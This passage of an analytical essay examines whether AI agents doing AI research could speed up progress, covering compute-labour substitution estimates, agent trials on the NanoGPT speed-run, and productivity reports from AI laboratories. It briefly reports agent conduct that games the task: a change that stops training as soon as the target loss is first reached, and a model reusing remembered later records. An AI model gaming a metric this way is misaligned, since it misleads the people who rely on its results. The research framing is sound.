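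The one-to-three ratio of research to training spending doesn't fit well with Epoch AI's accounts, even for OpenAI in 2024. The reported figures were $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research figure spread over several years, but Epoch AI says it isn't clear what these categories mean. Final runs cost only about $0.5 billion, so most of the "training" money must have gone on something else. Whitfill and Wu calculate training compute from published models, so their ratio is better applied to the cost of final runs. That would put research spending at about $160 million, but OpenAI spent roughly $4.5 billion on R&D compute other than final runs, which is 28 times as much.

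An error of that size would not affect the estimates of σ if it were the same in every year, because it would change only the constant in the equation. The estimates are wrong if the ratio changed over time. The table repeats the example above with different changes in the ratio.

| Research compute relative to training compute | σ with raw compute | σ with frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Falls to a fifth | 1.0 | 1.0 |
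| Stays the same | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Rises fivefold | 2.1 | 0.2 |

In the first row, spending on research compute and wages both rise 20-fold, and σ is 1 however one counts experiments. The two versions differ only to the extent that the compute share of the research budget has changed, and nobody outside the laboratories knows how much it has changed. Judging by the Olmo records, research compute seems to have grown faster than final runs at one small developer, while Davidson believes that final runs worldwide have grown faster than the supply of compute.

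The assumption causes a further problem in the regression for frontier experiments, which adjusts for training compute. Research compute is always a third of training compute in the data, so after this adjustment only the number of staff is left to explain. The figure of −0.10 means that staff numbers hardly varied with the relative price of labour at a given level of training compute, and it provides no independent information about how many experiments anyone ran.

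This also weakens an argument for preferring the frontier version. Whitfill and Wu point out that if the raw-compute version were correct, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't change the estimate of σ. But they calculated research compute from training compute, so adding training compute could easily change the estimate even if that version were correct. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. That seems right, and the estimates probably shouldn't change anyone's view much.

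The difference between the two values would matter a great deal if AI did all the research on fixed hardware. Whitfill and Wu derive conditions for explosive progress that depend on σ. If σ is above 1, the returns to research, r, must exceed 1. If σ is 1, r times labour's weight must exceed 1, so r must exceed 3 if that weight is a third. If σ is below 1, progress can't explode unless new ideas get easier to find as methods improve, and in that case human researchers alone would already be enough to cause the explosion.

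### Whether experiments become more expensive or cheaper

Davidson objects that this last condition holds the wrong thing fixed, because researchers need experiments and computing power is only a means of running them. If a laboratory's methods become twice as efficient, it can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability with the same computing power.

If compute efficiency, A, raises the number of experiments and the amount of AI labour in the same proportion, the ceiling disappears. Doubling both inputs doubles research effort at any value of σ, so research effort grows in proportion to A. The condition for accelerating progress is then r > 1, as in the simple model with AI labour alone.

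A sceptic can reply that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest runs. Suppose a laboratory has 300 units of compute for research, its final run takes 100, and a useful test takes a tenth of that. It can run 30 tests. After its methods become twice as efficient, it could repeat the old tests with five units each and run 60. But if it still uses 100 units for the final run and gets a better model, tests at a tenth of that size still need ten units each, and it can run only 30. Whitfill and Wu's second version assumes this, so efficiency gains don't increase the number of tests.

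On fixed hardware, a laboratory could avoid the problem for a while by not training more capable models and using the compute this saves for research. This works only if lessons from the existing level of capability still apply to more capable models. The Transformer saves much less compute in small runs than in large ones, so improvements of that kind reduce the compute needed for small experiments by less than they do for large runs. Methods that speed up AI researchers may also not speed up training, and if σ is below 1, whichever improves more slowly limits the result.

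One of Davidson's two answers to the sceptic is that researchers may learn to extrapolate from ever smaller tests. Whitfill and Wu include this possibility as a multiplier, x. If a test with a thousandth of the frontier's compute is as informative as a full-sized one, x is 1,000 and the laboratory can run 1,000 times as many useful experiments. A constant x doesn't affect their estimate of σ, but AI researchers who were better at extrapolating would raise x, which would loosen the compute limit without any new chips. When choosing between quite different datasets, Magnusson and colleagues got useful answers with 2% of the larger run's compute. Other choices need larger tests, and nobody has shown that the fraction of compute needed is falling.

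He also replies that the sceptic's argument implies algorithmic progress should already have slowed. The largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past decade, yet progress hasn't slowed. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth rates that support his premise. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, and total chip capacity about 3.3-fold. If those rates held for five years, the number of possible frontier-sized runs would fall to about a fifth of its starting level.

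This history is weaker evidence against the sceptic's view than it appears. The leading laboratories may have kept up their own experiments by buying a growing share of the world's chips. Their research staff also grew quickly over the same period, which may have made up for having fewer experiments. If the number of near-frontier experiments did fall at the laboratories making the progress, the history does count against the extreme case in which σ is zero and progress depends only on that number.

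### Experiments that could measure substitution

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argued in a 2025 essay that researchers had already learned most of what they could from statistics on past progress, and that laboratories or outside researchers should run experiments instead. They suggested giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each group innovated. They also proposed testing how well methods developed in small runs work in large ones.

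Cunningham and colleagues propose a trial that would randomly give some research teams more labour, some more experiment compute, and some both. Random assignment would solve the main problem with the historical record, which is that staff and compute grew together. They acknowledge that the trial would be expensive. A cheaper version would use AI labour in place of human labour, and the cheapest option is the survey of research managers mentioned in the first section, which asks about doubling labour and doubling compute.

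Doubling either input may be too small a change to settle the argument. Twice the labour raises research effort by a factor of 1.40 if σ is 0.83 and 1.41 if σ is 1 (first column of the table of ceilings). No manager could guess accurately enough to distinguish the two, and no realistic trial could detect the difference. A tenfold increase gives factors of 2.8 and 3.2, which are still hard to tell apart when research results vary so much between teams. A hundredfold increase gives 6 and 10.

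A laboratory could greatly change the ratio by cutting compute. With equal weights, a team with a tenth of its usual compute would achieve 46% of its normal research effort if σ were 2.58, 32% if it were 1, and 18% if it were 0.5. Such a trial would need few chips but would slow the team's progress, which may be why no laboratory has published one. The next-best evidence is researchers' guesses about the effect of losing compute, which a later section covers.

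Even a well-run trial would not settle the whole disagreement. Teams in one laboratory share code and results, so a team with few chips could use what others had learned from large runs, and the trial would make compute look less important than it is. A trial lasting only a few months might instead overstate the importance of compute, because teams would have little time to adapt to their new budgets. Somebody would also have to judge the methods each team produced, and Ho and Whitfill point out that checking whether a method works at frontier scale takes enough compute for a frontier training run, which few organisations have.

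AI labour is the most practical way to get a hundredfold change, since a laboratory can run many more agents without hiring anyone. However, the extra agents may repeat one another's work, as the apple-picking model predicts. If progress levelled off, the experimenters would have to work out whether the agents had run out of compute for experiments or run out of ideas.

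## Trials of AI agents that search for better training methods

AI agents are language models that can write code, run it and act on the results. They make it easy to propose changes to a training method, but each change still needs a training run to test it. If chips are the main limit on progress, most of the agents' proposals are likely to go untested. If tests are unreliable, agents are likely to report many improvements that disappear when someone repeats the test. If good ideas are scarce, agents are likely to progress quickly at first and then stall, even when more chips are available.

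Most trials use the same loop. An agent changes the training code, trains a small model and checks its score. It keeps the change if the score has improved and otherwise returns to the previous version. In Autoresearch, a program that Andrej Karpathy released in 2026, each run lasts five minutes, according to the summary *AI Agents Auto-Optimize Nanochat LLM Training on One GPU*. An agent can therefore test about 100 changes overnight on one chip. Unless the agent repeats its tests, a lucky run can look the same as a real improvement.

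### The NanoGPT speed-run

Several of these trials use the NanoGPT speed-run, a public contest that began in May 2024. Contestants use eight H100 chips to train a language model with 124 million parameters as quickly as possible until its loss on a fixed sample of web text falls to 3.28. They may change almost anything about the training. In an April history of the contest, METR (2026) counts 77 records by 36 contributors, who cut the time from 45 to 1.43 minutes.

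METR sorted the records by where their ideas came from, with help from an AI model. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries sped up training by a factor of 6.7, adapted techniques by a further factor of 3.0, and inventions by a further factor of 1.6. One of the inventions was the optimizer Muon, which has since been used to train larger models. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of those since January 2025.

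The contest measures time, which falls when a method needs fewer operations but also when chips perform each operation faster. Cunningham and colleagues treat the 700-fold improvement since 2019 in training a model to GPT-2's level as a gain in compute efficiency, but according to METR, the figure comes from Parker Whitfill's analysis of training time on fixed hardware. Whitfill and Hans Gundlach each estimate that the number of operations fell by only about 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year, or 27- to 41-fold over seven years. These estimates are much closer to the 16-fold gain that the MIT ablations imply for changes since the Transformer, so most of the apparent conflict with the MIT result disappears. They also imply lower returns to research, with r between 0.4 and 0.5 if research effort tripled every year.

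Testing in the speed-run takes very little compute. A full run now uses about 0.19 GPU-hours, roughly a 1,600th of what Hugging Face's standard proxy test uses. Two prolific contributors told METR that they had each spent about $3,000 to $4,000 on chips for all their records, less than a tenth of the value of their time. One of them said the bottleneck was ideas, not compute.

By April 2026, four records credited an AI agent alongside a person. One agent noticed that the compiled code had been silently ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. METR rated none of the four ideas as deep, but the ideas behind most recent human records weren't deep either. Four cases are too few for a comparison, and the records don't show how many failed attempts came before each success or how much guidance the agents had.

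### What $10,000 of agent work achieves

In its July note *Expenditure horizon*, METR (2026) compared agents with people on the speed-run by cost. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it and human contributors would make the same improvement. Below that budget the agent achieves more, and above it people do. This crossover occurs only if returns diminish faster for spending on agents than for spending on people.

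To estimate the human cost, METR asked the two contributors about six of their records. These took 142 hours of work and shortened training by 9.8% in total, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind every record, corrected for its tendency to guess too low, and settled on 16 hours for each 1%, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. The true cost may be much higher, because one contributor also spent around 500 hours over the year thinking and chatting about ideas. That is 28 hours for each of his 18 records, compared with an average of 24 hours of work on each of the six records.

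This cost seems to have stayed about the same while training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. In the Jones equation, that implies a β close to zero, meaning no diminishing returns over this range. METR doubts that the pattern would hold over a wider range. If β were 0.5, doubling the speed would have raised the cost of each 1% improvement by 41%, and the estimates of hours are too rough to rule out a rise of that size. The earliest records cost only about $200 for each 1%, but they mostly used ideas that other people had already paid to develop.

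METR then gave six models the code for record 78, which trains in 85.56 seconds. Each model could spend up to $10,000 over five days, with 32 H100 chips available throughout. The models could score solutions as often as they liked, and METR told them to confirm promising ones with eight runs. Afterwards, METR retested every claimed improvement at least 40 times.

GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 found no real improvements, although their own scores had shown some progress. The other four models had expenditure horizons of $600 to $3,300. Opus 4.8 cut training time by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%. Based on METR's estimate of the human cost, people would have cut it by about 4% for $10,000.

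Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 spent little before they stopped making even apparent progress. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 gained roughly the same amount each time their spending doubled, well into the thousands of dollars. Each further 1% therefore costs these models more than the last, while for humans the cost of each 1% stays the same. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, mostly different combinations of a few settings. Opus 4.8 tried dozens more settings after its last successful change.

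Experiments accounted for 70–90% of the cost of most runs, but much of that money probably paid for idle chips, so the high share is weak evidence that compute is the limit. If an agent kept all 32 chips for five days, it had 3,840 GPU-hours, enough for about 20,000 training runs, ignoring start-up time. With that many runs, GPT-5.5 could have tested each of its variants 30 times, so a shortage of tests probably didn't stop it.

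METR thinks a more efficient set-up would have lowered the cost but probably not raised the largest speed-up. If everything had cost a quarter as much, Opus 4.8 would have reached a gain of 1.3% for about $800 instead of $3,300. Its horizon would still have been no more than about $3,750, METR's estimate of what people charge for the 1.5% gain that the model found in total.

The dollar figures depend heavily on the estimate of human cost. If people needed $1,000 for each 1%, the horizon of Opus 4.8 would fall to $120, and if they needed $10,000, it would rise to $14,400. The gains are small whichever estimate is used.

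The speed-run's maintainer reviewed the agents' changes and would have accepted about 70% of them. The acceptable changes accounted for roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's, so the useful gains were about 0.9% and 0.5%. He particularly liked a faster data loader that GPT-5.5 wrote after studying how long each training step took. He would have rejected a change that stopped training the first time the loss reached the target. He described most of the work as "fiddling with knobs" and thought it would help less on other models.

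*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) quotes an example in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed warming up the learning rate over 197 steps, holding it steady for the first 30.45% of training, and changing the weight decay after 59.65%. Values that precise may fit one small model very well but provide little information about a larger one.

### Longer searches and newer models

The company Prime Intellect ran larger searches on another version of the speed-run, where contestants try to reach the target loss in as few training steps as possible. Contestants may change only the optimizer, the training schedule, the starting weights and some other settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks of work in which agents using GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 did about 10,000 runs, using about 14,000 hours of H200 chip time. The best result was 2,930 steps,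 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990.

The agents were good at combining known optimizers and tuning their settings. Prime Intellect also tried a phase in which every idea had to pass a novelty check, but neither agent improved on the baseline, according to company posts collected by the website Trendshift. Tests took no more compute than before, so the compute needed for testing can't explain this failure.

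A later trial, Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, covered 153 runs by 18 models, this time without internet access. The models started from a baseline of 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. The table shows the results for five of the models.

| Model | Steps saved in 24 hours | Steps saved in total | Agent time for best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 280 | 564 | 8.7 days |
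| Opus 5 | 245 | 370 | 2.9 days |
| Opus 4.8 | 110 | 272 | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 130 | 248 | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 56 | 56 | 1.1 days |

Fable 5 made half its progress on the first day. After that it slowed sharply, saving about 37 steps a day. Its final result closed 82% of the gap between the baseline and the human record.

Given the same 24 hours, Fable 5 saved five times as many steps as GPT-5.5. Prime Intellect attributes the gaps between models to which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them, and how they interpreted noisy results. Better judgement seems to have produced more progress from similar opportunities to test, as the search models predict.

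However, the agents may have made some of this progress by recalling existing methods. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the changes that worked resembled published ones. When METR started agents from an old speed-run record, Opus 4.7 openly applied improvements it knew from later records. METR excluded those runs from its results and found no sign of such knowledge for records after number 78.

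Agents can also find ways to test ideas with less compute. *Prime Agent* (2026), which describes a set of tools for running agents, reports that models sometimes simulated a new optimizer on artificial data before starting a training run. With these tools, Kimi K3 wrote its own function for screening ideas and used it for about 90 experiments, which produced 19 confirmed records, each an average over eight random seeds. With its developer's tools, the same model wrote no such function and finished at 2,974 steps, compared with 2,930 with the *Prime Agent* tools. The difference is small, and the paper chose settings in which its tools do well. Still, a compute limit would be weaker if agents could reduce the number of full runs they need by spending more effort on design.

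The variety of proposals may also matter. *AutoScientists* (2026) tested a group of agents that split into teams for architecture, training schedule and optimizer. The group started from a model that an earlier search of 50 experiments had improved. It accepted seven improvements in 93 experiments, though one was only a new measurement of the starting model's noise. A single agent with the same list of known dead ends accepted none in 100. The seven improvements together lowered the loss by about 0.5%, compared with 2% in the earlier search.

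*AutoResearch-RL* (2026) argues that once agents do the work, compute limits discovery rather than researchers' time, and reports that stopping unpromising runs early makes the search up to 2.4 times as efficient. Stopping early works only when early results predict final ones, but Wen and colleagues found that the loss curves of different optimizers can cross several times. The claim that compute limits discovery is also hard to reconcile with the trials in which agents had plenty of runs that needed little compute and still found little.

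Checking other people's results can also become a burden. OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest, for small models trained within ten minutes, received more than 2,000 entries in eight weeks. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports that coding agents made experiments easier to run but created new difficulties for reviewers.

### Gains beyond the speed-run

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, asks language models to propose programs, scores the programs automatically, and bases new proposals on the best ones. Google DeepMind reports that it found faster low-level chip code that cut Gemini's training time by about 1%. Engineers can check such code without training a model. Algorithmic progress at a threefold yearly rate delivers a 1% gain about every three days, but even 1% can save a lot of money on a frontier run.

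Anthropic reports much larger gains on an internal task in which its models speed up code that trains a small language model. The speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. Measured in doublings, the later speed-up is 3.6 times as large as the earlier one. Code that can become 52 times as fast must have had a lot of room for improvement, whereas METR's agents started from code that people had been optimising for almost two years. This difference in starting code probably explains much of the gap between Anthropic's result and METR's 1.5%. METR warns that agents may do well on "toy" problems without being able to improve highly optimised methods.

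In *Athanor* (2026), four agents spent 104 hours and about $12,000 post-training Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with four billion parameters, to perform well on six tasks. Its score rose from 15.9 to 67.3, compared with 66.5 for the version that the model's developer had tuned. The improvement carried over to similar tests that the agents couldn't see, where their version scored 48.2 and the developer's 47.9. The agents used public data and combined known methods, and the paper identifies the lack of variety in their ideas as the clearest limit.

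| Trial | Budget | Candidates | Gain | Where the gain held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, GPT-5.5 | Up to $10,000 | About 650 variants | About 1% less time | Same task, at least 40 repeats |
| Prime Intellect, May 2026 | 14,000 H200-hours | About 10,000 runs | 2% fewer steps than the human record | Same task |
| *AutoScientists* | 93 experiments | 93 | About 0.5% lower loss | Same task |
| *Athanor* | About $12,000 | Not comparable | Level with the developer's version | Separate tests, same model |

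These results show that agents can improve small models with modest budgets. They are much weaker evidence about whether the changes would help at larger scale, because the speed-run's model is tiny compared with frontier models. Muon shows that a speed-run discovery can transfer to larger models, but a person found it rather than an agent.

### Research without an automatic score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions with no score to improve. The questions came from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other concerned how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. An agent using Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model usage for each question, plus credits for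 experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's work.

Both papers were rejected, with scores of two and one out of six, although the engineering had gone well. The agents surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and they needed human help with only one software bug. Nine of the 11 colleagues who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

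The two agents had reasonable ideas, many of them similar to the researchers' own first approaches. But they abandoned the most ambitious ones within ten hours, after testing them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent, so a shortage of money doesn't explain why they rejected these ideas. They may have discarded good ideas because they treated negative results as final when their tests were too weak.

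The agents also got plenty of feedback from an AI reviewer, which never accepted a draft in 15 rounds and raised many of the faults that human reviewers later found. The agents usually responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI systems may judge research better than they produce it. But both final papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

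Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI system had written them. Another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in similar ways. Neither question was about making training more efficient. Kirgis and colleagues also point out that nobody knows how much of frontier AI development depends on this kind of open-ended research and how much consists of improving a well-defined score.

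### Whether cheap verification explains the results

Agents have done best where a program can score an attempt in minutes, and worst where an expert needs days to judge the result. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) report a similar pattern in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers on self-improving AI systems. They rank ways of checking an improvement from strongest to weakest, starting with formal proof checkers and ending with a model's opinion of its own work. Systems with stronger checks have improved more. Without outside feedback, language models mostly fail to correct their own reasoning and sometimes make it worse.

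This ranking is based on reliability, not cost. The speed-run's test is cheap, but it was noisy enough that GPT-5 mistook random variation for progress. The survey also can't show that better checks cause better results, because researchers can demonstrate a gain more easily with an automatic score. Developers also train models on tasks with automatic scores, so agents may succeed on them because they have had more practice. METR notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed whether it trains models on the speed-run.

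When tests take little compute, an agent can use trial and error in place of judgement. Running one of Hugging Face's proxy tests on each of GPT-5.5's 650 variants would have taken 195,000 GPU-hours. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, METR's entire budget would have paid for 13 such tests, and an agent that finds one useful change in a hundred would probably find none in 13.

But agents sometimes failed to make progress even when tests took little compute. They made none when Prime Intellect required novel ideas, and METR's agents stalled on a task where people were still finding improvements with very few chips. Chen and colleagues distinguish checking ideas from choosing which ones to check, and their ranking addresses only the checking. The trials suggest that choosing is also a serious limit.

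The explanation would be hard to defend if agents found large improvements in near-frontier training with only a handful of tests. A less expensive experiment would limit agents on the speed-run to 20 scored runs. If they did almost as well as with thousands, cheap testing could not be the main reason for their success. The explanation would also be weakened if agents had a fast, accurate grader for open-ended questions and still failed to answer them.

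If the explanation is broadly right, agents may produce temporary spurts of progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a spurt could end because the methods agents improve approach a ceiling, or because progress comes to depend on components that agents can't improve. METR's agents stalled apparently because they had run out of changes within their reach, as the apple-picking model predicts. A ceiling doesn't explain the stall, since by July the human record was faster than anything the agents had found.

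Components that agents can't improve could still end a spurt of progress. As low-level code gets faster, it makes up less of the cost of training, so speeding it up further would add less and less to overall efficiency.

New models could start another spurt of progress before the last one fades. In Prime Intellect's trial, Fable 5 saved about two and a half times as many steps in its first day as Opus 4.8 did. This is a large advance in finding improvements that can be tested with little compute. It is weaker evidence that agents will soon improve architectures whose benefits appear only in large runs, because Fable 5 still used techniques similar to those already in the literature.

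## Researchers' reports and the effect of AI labour inside laboratories

Researchers at AI laboratories can only guess how much they would gain from extra help and how much they would lose with fewer chips. But many of them have worked with AI agents since 2025, so one can also compare the help they report with their laboratories' progress. They report large gains, yet there is little sign so far that AI labour has made the models improve much faster.

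### Guesses about abundant labour

In 2024, David Owen published interviews with AI researchers for Epoch AI. As Forethought describes them, they covered which tasks AI research involves, how well AI systems could do those tasks, and when they might take them over. In its own interviews, Forethought assumed that AI would take over the tasks and asked what would follow. In its scenario, 30 AI copies replace each employee of an AI company, and each copy thinks 30 times as fast as the employee, which gives the 900-fold increase in labour mentioned earlier. The copies have their own chips, so they don't take any from experiments.

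The table gives the five researchers' answers as speed-ups. The overall figures come from answers such as "ten years of progress in four or five". The last two columns cover only the experimental part of a project.

| Researcher | One past project | Overall AI progress | Experiments without bugs | Better-designed experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5× | 1.5–3× | 1.3× | 1.15× |
| 2 | 2–10× | 3.3× | 1.5–2× | Less than from removing bugs |
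| 3 | 8–11×, perhaps far more | 20× | 2–5× | 2–4× |
| 4 | 10× | 2.5–10× | 2–5× | 2–5× |
| 5 | No estimate | 3–10× | 1.05× | 1.1–1.15× |

Some of these answers are hard to reconcile. Researcher 5 also expected gains of up to 20% from smaller experiments and 5% from better use of staff and chips. Multiplied together, the four gains give a speed-up of about 1.5 times, well short of the threefold to tenfold speed-up the same person expected overall. The rest would have to come from work that needs few experiments.

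One researcher said that AI copies could produce many specialised models, because fine-tuning uses little compute and is limited more by talent. Another suggested having most of the copies write training data. Under this plan, organised groups of models would solve problems that no single model could, and the company would train the next model to imitate their output.

Researchers disagreed about whether putting more thought into experiments would make them much more informative. One argued that good researchers already choose experiments about as well as noisy results allow. Another thought that a few experiments produce most of the value, so choosing better ones would help enormously. Several ideas that work on large models would have failed a test on a small one. One researcher gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which works on GPT-3 but might not have improved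 GPT-2.

Forethought thinks its interviewees best represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress. It interviewed them in March 2024, before they could have used agents like those of 2026.

### A guess about losing compute

Conversely, one critic of Josephson's survey, discussed earlier, guesses that algorithmic progress would be about half as fast with the same human researchers and a fifth of the compute. The critic assumes that the pace is proportional to a power of compute. An exponent of 0.5 gives a slowdown of 5^0.5, or about 2.2 times. An exponent of 0.43, which the critic worked out from survey figures behind the forecast *AI 2027*, gives a slowdown of 2.0 times.

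If AI did all the research, the critic would expect a larger slowdown, of about 3.5 times, because the laboratory would lose researchers as well as experiments. The formula adds 0.25 to the exponent for the lost researchers, and 5^0.75 is about 3.3, which the critic rounded up.

These estimates are judgements rather than measurements, and even a correct one would be weak evidence of how much extra labour could increase research effort. In the production function used earlier, with equal weights, cutting compute to a fifth leaves 54% of normal research effort if σ is 2.58 and 42% if σ is 0.83. An estimate of "about half" is consistent with both values, but only the lower σ implies a ceiling on what extra labour can achieve with compute fixed.

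### How much help people say they get

METR (2026) surveyed 349 engineers, researchers, academics and other technical workers between February and April 2026. It asked about speed and value separately. For example, using AI to build a data dashboard in an hour instead of a week is a huge gain in speed, but adds little value if the project hardly needed a dashboard. The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed. The median gain in value was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. With one wording, respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027.

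Even the value figures may be too high. In METR's trial in early 2025, developers overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. METR's own staff, who know that result well, reported the smallest gains in the new survey. Seven respondents claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. The survey also isn't a sample of leading laboratories, because METR found respondents mainly through GitHub, universities, social media and its own contacts. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied.

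Randomised trials would be more trustworthy, but they are getting harder to run. In a follow-up trial that METR (2026) described in February, returning developers finished tasks in an estimated 18% less time with AI. The interval ran from 38% less time to 9% more. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. If those were the tasks where AI helps most, the trial understates the benefit. METR plans to run shorter, more intensive experiments and may pay developers more.

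The largest published gains come from inside Anthropic. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a report on the model's abilities and risks), Anthropic put its technical staff's average productivity gain at about four times, compared with having no AI. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the figure comes from a March poll of 130 research staff. The poll covered output on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude some low-value extra work. Anthropic still expects the true gain to have been somewhat lower.

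Code output has grown even more. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Epoch AI found that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days, up from about 2% a year earlier.

OpenAI said in a July 2026 statement, quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally grew 100-fold in six months. The share must therefore have started below 1%. If it rose from 0.1% to 10%, for example, the extra AI labour would have raised research effort by at most about 10%, assuming, as Cunningham and colleagues do, that each input counts in proportion to its share of spending. This estimate leaves out any improvement in the models, which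 could let the same chips do more useful work, and the experiments that OpenAI could have run on those chips instead.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

Anthropic estimates that the roughly fourfold productivity gain it sees speeds up overall progress by less than a factor of two, partly because researchers need compute to check at scale whether promising ideas work. It adds that doubling the pace this way would take a productivity gain of about 40-fold, roughly ten times the current one.

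Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a blog post from an AI safety organisation, disputes both the fourfold gain and the 40-fold requirement. It asks how much faster employees would have to work, without AI, for the company to get as much done. Its low-confidence guess is 1.55 times. It then models the pace of algorithmic progress as

(labour speed)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

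and treats two-thirds of AI progress as algorithmic, with larger training runs supplying the rest. A true fourfold gain would make algorithmic progress about 2.15 times as fast and overall progress about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling the overall pace would take a labour gain of only about 5.3 times.

The next table shows how much the exponent on labour matters. It keeps Redwood Research's division of progress into two-thirds and one-third. The first row gives the exponent at which a 40-fold gain would double overall progress, as Anthropic's estimate requires.

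| Exponent on labour | Basis | Overall pace if labour speeds up 1.55× | Overall pace if it speeds up 4× | Labour gain needed to double the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Implied by Anthropic's estimate | 1.08× | 1.3× | About 40× |
| 0.33 | Salaries' share of the cost of developing models | 1.10× | 1.4× | 16× |
| 0.55 | Redwood Research's main guess | 1.18× | 1.8× | 5.3× |
| 0.7 | The highest exponent Redwood Research finds somewhat plausible | 1.24× | 2.1× | 3.7× |

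On the same assumptions, the range of 2 to 20 times from Forethought's interviews implies an average exponent between 0.13 and 0.5, so Anthropic's implied figure is not unusually low. However, the interviewees were imagining a 900-fold increase in labour, and the first fourfold increase probably helps more than the last.

Anthropic's lower exponent deserves some weight because the company has access to its own records of experiments and staff time, but it hasn't published the calculation. As Redwood Research points out, the poll's respondents may also have had something vaguer in mind than working four times as fast. If their true gain was 1.55-fold, ten times that is about 16-fold, and the exponent that fits Anthropic's claim rises to 0.33.

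### What has happened to the pace of progress

Anthropic found that its models had started to improve faster. It built its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, using many internal benchmarks, and fitted one line to its older models and another to its recent ones. It tried three different models as the dividing point, and the recent slope was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the older one. The estimate is uncertain because few benchmarks are hard enough to measure Mythos Preview accurately and the recent lines are fitted to only a handful of models.

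Anthropic attributes the faster improvement to human research. It interviewed the people responsible for the gains it could identify, and they said they had received little significant help from AI. The public can't check this because the details are confidential, although Anthropic gave external reviewers more information. If Anthropic is right, some good human ideas contributed more to its trend than all of its AI labour up to that point, which suggests that ideas can be scarce when a laboratory has a lot of compute. Those ideas may have needed large experiments, so the episode doesn't count against the compute claim.

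Later documents don't describe a runaway acceleration either. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was well below its human engineers at AI research and development and was on the expected trend. OpenAI reported that none of its GPT-5.6 models reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. But both companies were judging what the models can do, and a laboratory's research could speed up well before a model could replace its engineers.

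The public version of the index has risen fairly steadily, by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In September 2026, Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the top score of 166, with Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. If labour sped up fourfold and Redwood Research's exponent is right, the yearly rise should increase from 14 points to about 25. With the same speedup and the exponent implied by Anthropic's estimate, it should increase to about 18. If labour sped up only 1.55 times, Redwood Research's exponent would give about 17.

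Half a year at those rates would add about five, two and one extra points respectively. The two smaller gains wouldn't yet be visible in the index, because one or two points is no more than the gap between the two leading models. The steady rise is evidence against a large gain in labour combined with a high exponent, but it doesn't show whether experiments are holding a laboratory back or its researchers have gained less than they think.

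### Why more labour may not have shown up

Anthropic itself partly endorses the explanation that experiments are in short supply. *When AI builds itself* says that large-scale research progress depends mostly on tools and resources, which determine how many experiments a laboratory can run and how quickly. It also reports that agents working on an AI safety problem recovered 97% of a performance gap at a cost of about $18,000, while two human researchers had recovered 23%, but that the agents' result didn't carry over cleanly to production-scale models. Figures on how long experiments wait for chips, and whether the wait has grown as staff use more agents, would test this explanation better than anything published so far.

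Better judgement about what to test could ease this limit, and there is some evidence that models' judgement is improving. Anthropic collected 129 points in research sessions just before a researcher went down an unproductive path, and asked its models what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which knew how each session had ended, preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. But Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had made a poor choice, so the result doesn't show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers in general.

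The added labour may also be less useful than the volume of code suggests. In the first weeks of internal use, Anthropic's staff credited Mythos Preview with several major research contributions. On closer inspection, each contribution was real but smaller than staff had first thought, or different in kind, and sometimes the model had only carried out an approach that a person had specified. One of 18 employees in a separate survey thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer.

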